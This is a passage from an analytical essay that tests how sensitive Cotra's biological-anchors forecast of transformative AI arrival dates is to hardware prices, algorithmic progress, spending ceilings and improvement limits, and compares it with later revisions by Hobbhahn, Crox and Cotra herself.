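The tournament's figure of 4.1 years is probably too long for this purpose. Participants forecast the retail price of a widely used processor, so, as Hadshar points out, they had no reason to include savings specific to machine learning. Some also worked from outdated data and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than the prices at the time. Epoch AI's estimate covers the right kind of chip, but only over three years, and it leaves out networking, buildings and electricity.

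Three years of rapid price declines may also be a poor guide to the next thirty, because some of the savings can happen only once. Cotra expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-off improvement within five to ten years. Communication between parts of the hardware accounted for 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost, and she thought that keeping memory closer to the processor could cut total costs by a factor of three. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could halve them again. Together these savings equal six and a half years of progress at her default rate. If prices halve every 1.7 years until 2030 and every 2.5 years after that, the median moves only about a year earlier, to 2051.

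Scarcity could raise prices instead. Chip rents rose 30% in early 2026, after the period covered by Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar. A permanent 30% increase would delay the median by half a year and take half a percentage point off the probability by 2030. A shortage would have to last for decades, or keep getting worse, to matter as much as a change in the trend.

A longer-term worry is the cost of chip factories. A reader from the chip industry argued under the same post that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18, which started operating in 2020, cost $17 billion. If both trends continued from there, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080, so factory costs have to start growing more slowly well before then. If progress in chips depends on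 ever more expensive factories, the price of compute will fall much more slowly once factory spending can't outgrow the economy. Another reader replied that more expensive factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The objection mainly concerns the decades after 2040, when the model relies most on hardware.

### Where Cotra's algorithmic estimate came from

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, according to a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown took six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement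 halved about every 16 months.

Two other sources gave roughly similar rates. On the same hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Katja Grace studied six fields in 2013, and Paul Christiano thought her results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as image classification but can't measure progress towards a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need better methods for several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

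This adjustment moves the median more than any of the changes to the spending ceiling. With the unadjusted 16-month halving time and no improvement limit, the median is about 2043, nine years earlier than Cotra's.

### What later measurements found

Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis for Epoch AI, published in December 2022 and cited by Hadshar, put the halving time at nine months. Like Cotra's source, they studied image classifiers, so part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the data and method, not the task. Astral Codex Ten emphasises the task, citing later research that found measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where many improvements remain. On this account, matching AlexNet was an easy task and so a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

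*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates for language models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is almost a threefold drop each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic guesses about four times.

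The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's figure is a guess, although he can see unpublished work. Gundlach and colleagues start from the price of using models. They look at open models to reduce the effect of competition on profit margins, then divide out the fall in hardware prices. A model can become cheaper to use without becoming cheaper to train, so their result may not carry over to Cotra's input. Only Epoch AI's estimate measures training compute directly, and it covers language models rather than the transformative model in Cotra's calculation. Her reason for adjusting the rate downwards therefore still applies to some extent.

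| Rate of algorithmic progress | Median, no limit | Median, thousandfold limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years (reconstruction's default) | 2052 | 2052 |
| Halving every 1.6 years (tournament) | 2045 | 2050 |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2043 | 2050 |
| Halving every 9 months (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2038 | 2050 |
| Threefold a year | 2037 | 2050 |
| Fourfold a year | 2035 | 2050 |

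If algorithms improve threefold a year without limit, they add 1.58 doublings of effective compute a year, more than hardware and spending combined. Effective compute then grows by 2.48 doublings a year and takes 11.6 years to complete the 28.9 doublings needed for the median.

In that case the median comes before the original saturation date of 2042, so the 1% ceiling no longer affects it. The largest run in late 2036 costs about $56 billion, or 0.16% of GDP. Any ceiling above that level, or no ceiling at all, gives the same median.

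The probability of transformative AI by 2030 rises to 16%, and the probability by 2040 rises to roughly 65%. The 2040 figure is approximate because it depends on the part of the baseline curve beyond the median, where there are few published values. Effective compute in 2040 is two and a half orders of magnitude above the level that gives 50%, and each order of magnitude in that range adds somewhere between five and nine percentage points.

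### What the improvement limit does

The right-hand column of the table is almost constant because algorithmic progress is limited to a thousandfold gain, or 9.97 doublings. At the default rate, algorithms have already supplied 9.0 of these by 2052, so faster progress can add less than one more by that year. Hardware and spending have to supply the other 18.9 doublings, which takes until about 2050. Any halving time shorter than two and a half years gives the same date, because algorithms reach their limit before 2050.

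Cotra's report limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce each anchor's compute requirement. For example, the median for the medium-horizon anchor starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and can fall only to 3 × 10³¹. The reconstruction applies this thousandfold limit to every anchor, whereas Cotra's limits vary by anchor. The dates below count progress from 2025, when the model's forecast begins.

| Anchor | Cotra's halving time | Limit | Limit reached at her rate | Limit reached at threefold a year |
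|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | factor of 100 | 2048 | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | factor of 100 | 2045 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 years | factor of 1,000 | 2055 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | factor of 1,000 | 2045 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | factor of 10,000 | 2052 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2 years | factor of 100,000 | 2058 | 2035 |

On Cotra's own settings, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its limit on algorithmic progress seven years before the median date of 2052. Only the genome and evolution anchors, which together carry 20% of the weight, could still benefit from faster progress by 2052. The reconstruction's two-year shift is therefore probably an overestimate, and faster algorithmic progress might barely change the full model's median.

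Algorithmic progress might slow gradually near the limit instead of stopping abruptly. If it followed a logistic curve, algorithms would still be one doubling short of the limit in the year when the simple version reaches it. That gap could matter in the early 2030s, but with threefold progress a year it disappears long before 2050.

The limit on algorithmic progress has less effect on earlier dates. If algorithms improve threefold a year up to a thousandfold gain, the probability by 2040 is 36%, ten points above the baseline, even though the median moves by only two years. By 2040, the default rate produces only half of the doublings the limit allows, so reaching the full gain early adds five more. The 16% probability by 2030 hardly changes, although the stricter hundredfold limit on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would lower it by up to two points.

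With threefold progress a year, raising the limit from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold moves the median from 2050 to 2042, and raising it to a hundred-thousandfold moves the median to 2039. The choice of limit therefore matters more than the exact speed of progress, at least among the recent estimates.

### Is the limit realistic?

Cotra argues that training that needs less compute has less waste to remove. This is a reason to treat the anchors differently, but it doesn't establish that gains under the medium-horizon anchor are limited to a thousandfold.

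Recent algorithmic progress counts against the strictest limits. Epoch AI's eight-month halving time implies a gain of about 180-fold over the five years from 2020 to 2025, and a threefold improvement each year implies 243-fold. Both exceed the hundredfold limit that Cotra set for the short-horizon anchor, which assumes training much like that of a language model. The limit could still hold if most of these gains won't carry over to a transformative model, but that would also justify assuming a slower rate of progress.

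The human brain suggests that much larger gains are possible. The floor for the medium-horizon anchor is about 30 million times higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP behind the lifetime anchor. Supporters of a limit can reply that evolution had already shaped the brain to learn efficiently, and that engineers may have no easy way to copy the result. That reply makes a floor plausible but doesn't establish how high it should be.

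Unlimited progress isn't credible for long either. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the medium-horizon requirement would fall to about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP by 2050, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and less than a brain performs in a childhood. The 2037 median requires a smaller gain, about 350,000-fold from 2025, but even that is more than three times the limit Cotra allowed for the evolution anchor, the highest of her six limits.

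The starting level of algorithmic efficiency raises a similar problem. Cotra's default settings give the same compute requirement in 2025 as with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five years, the model omits 7.9 doublings of efficiency. With no limit on total algorithmic gains, adding these doublings moves the median to 2042 if later progress follows the slow default rate, and to 2033 if threefold progress continues. With a thousandfold limit counted from 2020, the median is again 2050, because the total gain available by then is the same.

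### Ranking the inputs

A ranking of the inputs depends on which changes count as equally large. One approach is to change every input by the same factor. In the table, levels, such as the ceiling or the 2025 price of compute, change by a factor of ten, and growth rates double.

| Change to one input | Median arrival date | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 8% | 26% |
| Ceiling ten times higher | 2048 | 8% | 26% |
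| Largest run in 2025 costs ten times more | 2052 | 12% | 28% |
| Ten times more FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 2048 | 12% | 32% |
| Spending grows twice as fast | 2052 | 11% | 28% |
| Hardware prices fall twice as fast | 2043 | 11% | 39% |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast, no limit | 2044 | 10% | 36% |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast, thousandfold limit | 2050 | 10% | 36% |

If spending grows twice as fast, it reaches its ceiling in 2033 instead of 2042, but the median date doesn't change because the ceiling stays the same. Doubling the speed of hardware progress moves the median by nine years, slightly more than doubling the speed of algorithmic progress does, because hardware supplies more of the growth in the baseline.

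Changing each input by the same factor shows how the calculation works, but it ignores how wrong each input might be. The spending ceiling could plausibly be off by a factor of ten, but an error that large in the 2025 price of compute would now be surprising. Algorithms may be improving almost five times as fast as the reconstruction assumes, but nobody has evidence of a similar error in the hardware trend.

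The other approach varies each input over its plausible range, from the value that makes transformative AI least likely to the value that makes it most likely. The ceiling ranges from 0.1% to 10% of GDP on Cotra's schedule. The saturation dates come from the low and high spending cases with a 1% ceiling.

| Input and range | Median arrival date | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, no limit: halving every 3.5 years to threefold a year | 2054–2037 | 8–16% | 25–65% |
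| Hardware trend: price halving every 4.1 to 1.7 years | 2059–2047 | 7–9% | 22–30% |
| Spending ceiling: 0.1% to 10% | 2056–2048 | 8% | 22–26% |
| Hardware level in 2025: 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar | 2052–2048 | 8–12% | 26–32% |
| Algorithms, thousandfold limit: same rates | 2054–2050 | 8–16% | 25–36% |
| Saturation date: 2046 to 2032 | 2052 | 6–13% | 23–28% |

The rows are ordered by their effect on the median, but the order is different for the probabilities by 2030 and 2040. The pace of algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the 2030 probability, followed closely by the cost and growth of training runs, while the ceiling has no effect. Algorithmic progress also has the largest effect on the 2040 probability, even with the thousandfold limit. The ceiling has the smallest effect on the 2040 probability if spending follows Cotra's schedule, but in the central spending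 case the same range of ceilings gives probabilities from 22% to 35%, a wider spread than the hardware trend produces.

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the median date only if there is no limit on that progress. With the limit, it moves the median by about four years, half as much as the spending ceiling does, and the hardware trend has the largest effect. The 2059 date for slow hardware progress is also too early if the limit applies, because algorithms would stop improving before then and the median would move to about 2063.

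The hardware trend moves the median more than the ceiling does only if the range of halving times includes the tournament's 4.1 years. A narrower range of two to three years, which leaves out both the tournament's figure and the fastest recent estimate, gives medians from 2049 to 2055, a spread of about six years, compared with eight for the ceiling. But the ceiling's eight-year spread comes from varying it by a factor of a hundred. Varying it from 0.3% to 3% of GDP moves the median by only four years.

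## Does changing one input at a time give the right ranking?

The single-input ranking holds only while the other inputs stay near Cotra's defaults. A tenfold rise in the spending ceiling shifts the forecast by 4.3 years at those defaults, 1.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 7.5 years once algorithms can improve no further. Forecasters who changed several inputs together mostly got medians between 2028 and 2041. The largest part of their shift came from lower estimates of the compute that transformative AI needs, an input the ranking leaves out.

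### The ceiling under different rates of progress

Raising the spending ceiling tenfold brings the forecast date forward by less when the other inputs are growing faster. Their combined growth is 0.78 doublings a year by default, 2.03 with threefold algorithmic gains, and 0.44 when only hardware and GDP are still growing.

The table gives the reconstruction's medians for the central spending case.

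| Algorithmic progress | Ceiling 0.1% | Ceiling 1% | Ceiling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years, no limit | 2056 | 2052 | 2048 |
| Threefold a year, no limit | 2037 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Threefold a year, thousandfold limit | 2057 | 2050 | 2042 |

The same hundredfold range of ceilings moves the median by eight years in the first row, two in the second and 15 in the third. In the third row, algorithms provide no further gains after 2031, so any later progress must come from spending and hardware. The hardware trend therefore matters more too. Shortening the hardware halving time from 4.1 to 1.7 years moves the median from 2063 to 2042 with the limit on algorithmic gains, but moves it by less than two years without that limit.

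Changing the inputs together also has a larger effect than the sum of changing each alone. Starting from Cotra's defaults, a 10% ceiling alone brings the median forward by three and a half years, threefold algorithmic progress with the thousandfold limit brings it forward by two, and the central spending schedule doesn't move it. All three together bring it forward by almost ten years. The inputs interact because a high ceiling has little effect when spending climbs too slowly to reach it, while a low ceiling can stop fast spending before it moves the median much.

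If algorithms improve quickly and without limit, the ceiling delays the median date by about a year for most spending growth rates near the measured one. If spending starts at $400 million and grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2032 or 2033, and the median date is 2035. Without the ceiling, the median would be 2034. If spending only doubles each year, it reaches the ceiling a few months before the median date, and removing the ceiling moves the median two or three months earlier.

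### Hobbhahn's version

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adapted Cotra's notebook in 2022. His list of changed inputs doesn't include spending.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of compute requirements (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Halving time of the price of compute (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
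| Model's processing power compared with the brain's | 10 times | one-third | one-tenth |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median arrival date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn thought the brain was an inefficient benchmark. Humans learn from little data and can't learn in parallel, so their brains may have to be bigger than a neural network would. He also expected AI tools to speed up research on algorithms. His doubts about hardware favored a later forecast, but he withdrew them in 2023, when he also moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

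The reconstruction can roughly separate the effects of his changes. According to a comment under Cotra's 2022 update, the data needed for training in Cotra's report grows with the 0.8 power of model size, so a model 30 times smaller needs about 500 times less training compute. The smaller model alone moves the median from 2052 to 2041. His faster algorithms alone move it to 2050 if the thousandfold limit applies. The smaller model and both of his growth rates together move it to 2038, and his new weights on the anchors plausibly account for the other two years.

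On Cotra's spending schedule, the largest run in 2036 costs 0.13% of GDP, so any ceiling above that would leave Hobbhahn's median unchanged.

### Cotra's revision

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 by judgment rather than by rerunning the notebook. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top three all lower the compute requirement.

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she had lowered the bar to automating most machine learning research, which she thought would be enough because the resulting systems would quickly build better ones. She had expected the original model to need the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which seemed to take a lot of compute to train, but AI research might not require this ability. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language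 model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Such a model has a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor, so it needs about 32 times less compute.

Spending comes fourth on her list, and only as part of a wider point about how investment and research drive each other. The list doesn't include a higher ceiling.

### Crox's update of the successor model

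In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to biological anchors in which AI systems speed up AI research as they improve. John Crox updated it in 2025. Crox forecasts when the economy will be fully automated, which is a more demanding milestone than the one Cotra forecasts, and he says the original model gives a date of about 2040.

Crox made two changes. He replaced the growth rates with newer measurements from Epoch AI, which raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. This change by itself moved the date to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes a fixed distance of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so placing current systems on that scale cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 ×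 10³². This change by itself moved the date to 2032.

Making both changes together gave a date of late 2028. The requirement mattered more than all the growth rates combined, although Crox admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The average date across his wider set of scenarios is 2030. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation by the end of 2026, which is now less than three months away.

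Spending limits work differently in these models. Davidson capped training's share of the world's compute at 10%, and on his original settings that cap starts to limit training around 2029, long before Cotra's ceiling does. Crox instead slows the growth of training compute in his scenarios, from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, reasoning that each leading company would otherwise need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

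### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Astral Codex Ten used Crox's work in February 2026 to explain why Cotra's date was too late. It concluded that she got spending and hardware prices nearly right, but put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was really 200%, and that this error was enough to throw off the forecast.

That account probably misstates how fast Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow. It gives 3.6-fold a year, compared with actual growth of 10.7-fold, but it also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth of physical compute, before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's defaults multiply out to 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Crox gives for Davidson's original model. The forecast was therefore probably further off than the account implies. Over five years, the shortfall is a factor of about 1,400 if the expected growth was 2.5-fold a year,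 compared with 230 if it was 3.6-fold.

The correction also changes which inputs are to blame. Measured in doublings, algorithms explain nearly 60% of the gap between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold growth, and physical compute explains the rest. Longer training runs account for part of the physical compute share, and Astral Codex Ten counts them separately from willingness to spend. But Cotra defines spending as the cost of a whole run, which rises with the run's length. By that definition, her forecast of spending growth was also too low.

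Astral Codex Ten adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In the reconstruction, this is true only without the improvement limit, which moves the median from 2037 to 2050. The article also credits Epoch AI's growth figures with moving Davidson's model to 2030, but in Crox's own breakdown those figures move it only to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounts for the remaining shift.

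### Does the compute requirement outweigh everything else?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued for years that changing one input at a time gives the right ranking. He said that keeping Cotra's other inputs and substituting a requirement distribution he found reasonable gave a median around 2030, and that a more extreme distribution than hers could push the date back as far as one liked. Hadshar replied that this depends on which distribution one starts from. The growth inputs may hardly matter for somebody who shares Kokotajlo's distribution, but with Cotra's, the forecasting tournament's inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

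The reconstruction mostly supports both. The next table shows the year when affordable compute reaches each anchor's median requirement under Cotra's spending schedule.

| Anchor | Ceiling 1% | Ceiling 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2040 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2046 |
| Long horizon | 2059 | 2055 |
| Evolution | 2076 | 2072 |

Choosing between the short and long horizons moves the date by almost 20 years, more than any plausible change to the ceiling. This choice also determines whether the ceiling matters, since changing the ceiling moves the date by the full four years under either of the last two anchors and not at all under the first three.

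For the median to be 2030, the typical requirement has to fall to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly seven orders of magnitude below the level at which Cotra's model reaches 50%. With a requirement that low, starting spending at $1 billion in 2025 and using the tournament's 8.4-year doubling time delays the median only to 2032. Starting at the tournament's $35 million instead would delay it to 2038. Kokotajlo's date was therefore less robust to the tournament's forecasts than he suggested, but that starting level has since proved far too low.

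Faster algorithmic progress also makes the requirement matter less. If algorithms improve threefold a year without limit, the short-horizon date is 2032 and the long-horizon date is 2039, a gap of seven years instead of 20. This is probably why Astral Codex Ten says that differences between the horizons matter very little compared with algorithmic progress.

Comparing the compute requirement with the other inputs is slightly unfair, because the model already has a distribution for it. Someone who thinks the short and long horizons are both possible doesn't need to rerun the model, since the forecast's 18% probability by 2036 and median of 2052 already average over them. Kokotajlo disagrees about the shape of that distribution, and Epoch AI considers the question "significantly trickier" than the three growth trends.

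Recent evidence on the horizon length can be read in two ways. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known difficulty, finds that they can handle tasks that take people hours. These systems learned mostly by predicting the next word, which suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra feared and would favour a lower compute requirement. Astral Codex Ten instead takes METR's finding to rule out the shortest horizon, since systems can already do tasks longer than a few seconds and have not been transformative. But METR measures how long a task takes a human, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how much experience a model needs before a change in it shows an effect.

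A more basic doubt is whether the distribution describes the algorithms of 2020. Cotra estimated how far machines lag behind biology by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a chip's energy use with the brain's. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on the same site, relays commenter David Schneider-Joseph's point that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about 2020 in particular. If the estimate described algorithms from another year, the size of the error would depend on how fast algorithms improve. Twenty years of progress amounts to two orders of magnitude at the reconstruction's default rate and nine and a half at threefold a year. The requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress are therefore harder to separate than the model's layout suggests.

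### Can the inputs be tuned to give any date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longstanding critic of the model, thinks its parameters can be chosen to fit a forecast someone already believes. When Kokotajlo said he had adjusted Cotra's parameters one by one and arrived at about 2030, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people in general fit models to what they already believe.

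Cotra's own settings leave a lot of room for this. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her medians as 2090 with conservative settings, 2050 with best-guess settings and 2040 with aggressive ones. But data now limit some of the inputs. The largest run of 2025 can no longer be set at $35 million, and the price of compute that year is known to within a factor of a few. The complaint applies more to the requirement, the improvement limit and the ceiling, which three years of spending data barely constrain.

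Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes most of the criticism. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model assumes, and he agrees that the model leaves out factors that will certainly matter. He uses it to decide which probabilities are defensible:

| By the year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
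|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

This defence works well for the ceiling. Any ceiling from 0.1% to 10% of GDP keeps the reconstruction's probabilities inside all three ranges, both on Cotra's schedule and in the central case. It works less well for algorithms. With threefold progress, no limit and central spending, the probability by 2036 is just over 50%, and Cotra's conservative settings give only 2% for the same year. So the bounds depend on the inputs, although only a large change in the more influential ones moves the probabilities outside them.

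### When one input drives another

The reconstruction treats spending, hardware and algorithms as separate trends. In practice they affect each other, and some of these interactions would change how much the forecast depends on the ceiling.

Heavy spending can raise the price of chips. If chip prices doubled when the cost of the largest run rose tenfold, the developer would get only five times as much compute, and a tenfold higher ceiling would bring the median forward by three years instead of 4.3. Over a longer period, the effect on prices could weaken or reverse, because large orders pay for new factories.

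Spending also pays for algorithmic research. In 2022, Cotra thought that a model in which progress depends on investment should replace her simple trend lines. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. To match threefold progress a year, Crox had to assume that these inputs were growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth stops, algorithmic progress slows as well.

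In the extreme case where research inputs rise exactly in step with the cost of the largest run, both would grow at only 3% a year after saturation, and effective compute would eventually grow by 0.5 doublings a year. A tenfold higher ceiling would then supply 7.5 doublings, including the extra algorithmic gains, which equals 15 years of growth at that rate. The true figure is probably much lower, because a limit on one run doesn't limit a research budget. Within a fixed budget, a bigger final run even leaves fewer chips for experiments.

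The third link is the effect of AI's usefulness on spending. Karnofsky describes a loop in which profitable applications attract investment, which improves algorithms and hardware, which makes more applications profitable. Crox similarly doubts that companies would spend close to a trillion dollars unless their systems already looked close to full automation. On this view the ceiling isn't an input, because whether developers will spend 1% of GDP on a run depends on whether earlier runs have paid off.

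The spending ceiling may depend on how much compute transformative AI requires. If it requires little, it arrives before the ceiling matters. If it requires a great deal, the systems of the 2030s may disappoint investors, and spending could stall at, say, 0.1% of GDP. The long-horizon date would then be 2063 or 2064 instead of 2059, while the short-horizon date would stay at about 2040 if spending slowed only after that. But useful systems can earn a lot of money without being close to transformative, so the ceiling could be high even when the compute requirement is high. The sign of the correlation between the ceiling and the requirement is therefore uncertain, and varying the ceiling alone assumes that the correlation is zero.

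### Ranges in place of single values

Hobbhahn also complained that the model is overconfident because its growth inputs are single numbers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that using distributions instead would have shown that algorithmic progress is a crucial term and given early dates more probability.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model works this way. Its default 80% interval for algorithmic progress is 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold. The model repeatedly draws a value from each such range. Results vary slightly between runs, so Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs. With the default inputs, the probability rises from 70% by 2050 to only 80% by 2100.

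The reconstruction can apply the same idea crudely by giving half the weight to the default rate of algorithmic progress, a quarter to threefold progress with the thousandfold limit, and a quarter to threefold progress without it. On Cotra's spending schedule, the probability is then 12% by 2030 and about 38% by 2040, and the median is about 2046. The early probabilities rise because fast progress can add almost 40 percentage points to the 26% for 2040, while slow progress can subtract only a few.

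The ceiling's effect is also averaged. Raising the ceiling tenfold brings this mixed median forward by a little over a year on Cotra's schedule and by about four years in the central spending case. So the ceiling still matters despite uncertainty about algorithms, at least if spending grows as fast as it has recently.

### Allowing for what has already not happened

All the probabilities so far start from 2020 or 2025. As of October 2026, nobody has trained a transformative model, so the probability the forecast assigned to earlier dates has to be removed. Cotra made a similar adjustment in 2020, when she lowered the weight on requirements that existing runs had already met. Hobbhahn thought she had lowered it too much, since he could imagine a model like GPT-5 being transformative, but GPT-5 has since been released and was not transformative.

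The default model has no published value for 2026. Losing just under one percentage point per doubling of effective compute, as in Hadshar's runs, would put it at about 4%. The probability of arrival by 2030, given no arrival so far, is then

(8% − 4%) ÷ (100% − 4%) ≈ 4%

The same correction lowers the central spending case from 10% to 6% and threefold algorithmic progress from 16% to about 11%. The default probability for 2040 falls only from 26% to 23%, and the median moves from 2052 to 2053. For 2030, central spending is still about two percentage points above the default, but that gap is now half of the default figure instead of a quarter.

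Forecasts that put more probability on early dates lose more of it when those dates are removed. Cotra's 2022 forecast put 10% of the probability before about 2026, 50% before 2040 and 60% before 2050. Removing the first 10% and changing nothing else would move her median from 2040 to about 2045. Hobbhahn's best guess had 10% by 2025, and the same step would move his median from 2036 to 2039 or later.

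There are two reasons not to apply this correction mechanically. Hobbhahn allowed up to four years for engineering, training and economic effects after the compute becomes affordable, so a requirement that developers could first afford in 2025 isn't yet ruled out. Progress since 2020 has also been faster than the model assumed, which is evidence for earlier dates. Subtracting the missed years without also updating the growth rates and the requirement would count only the evidence for delay.
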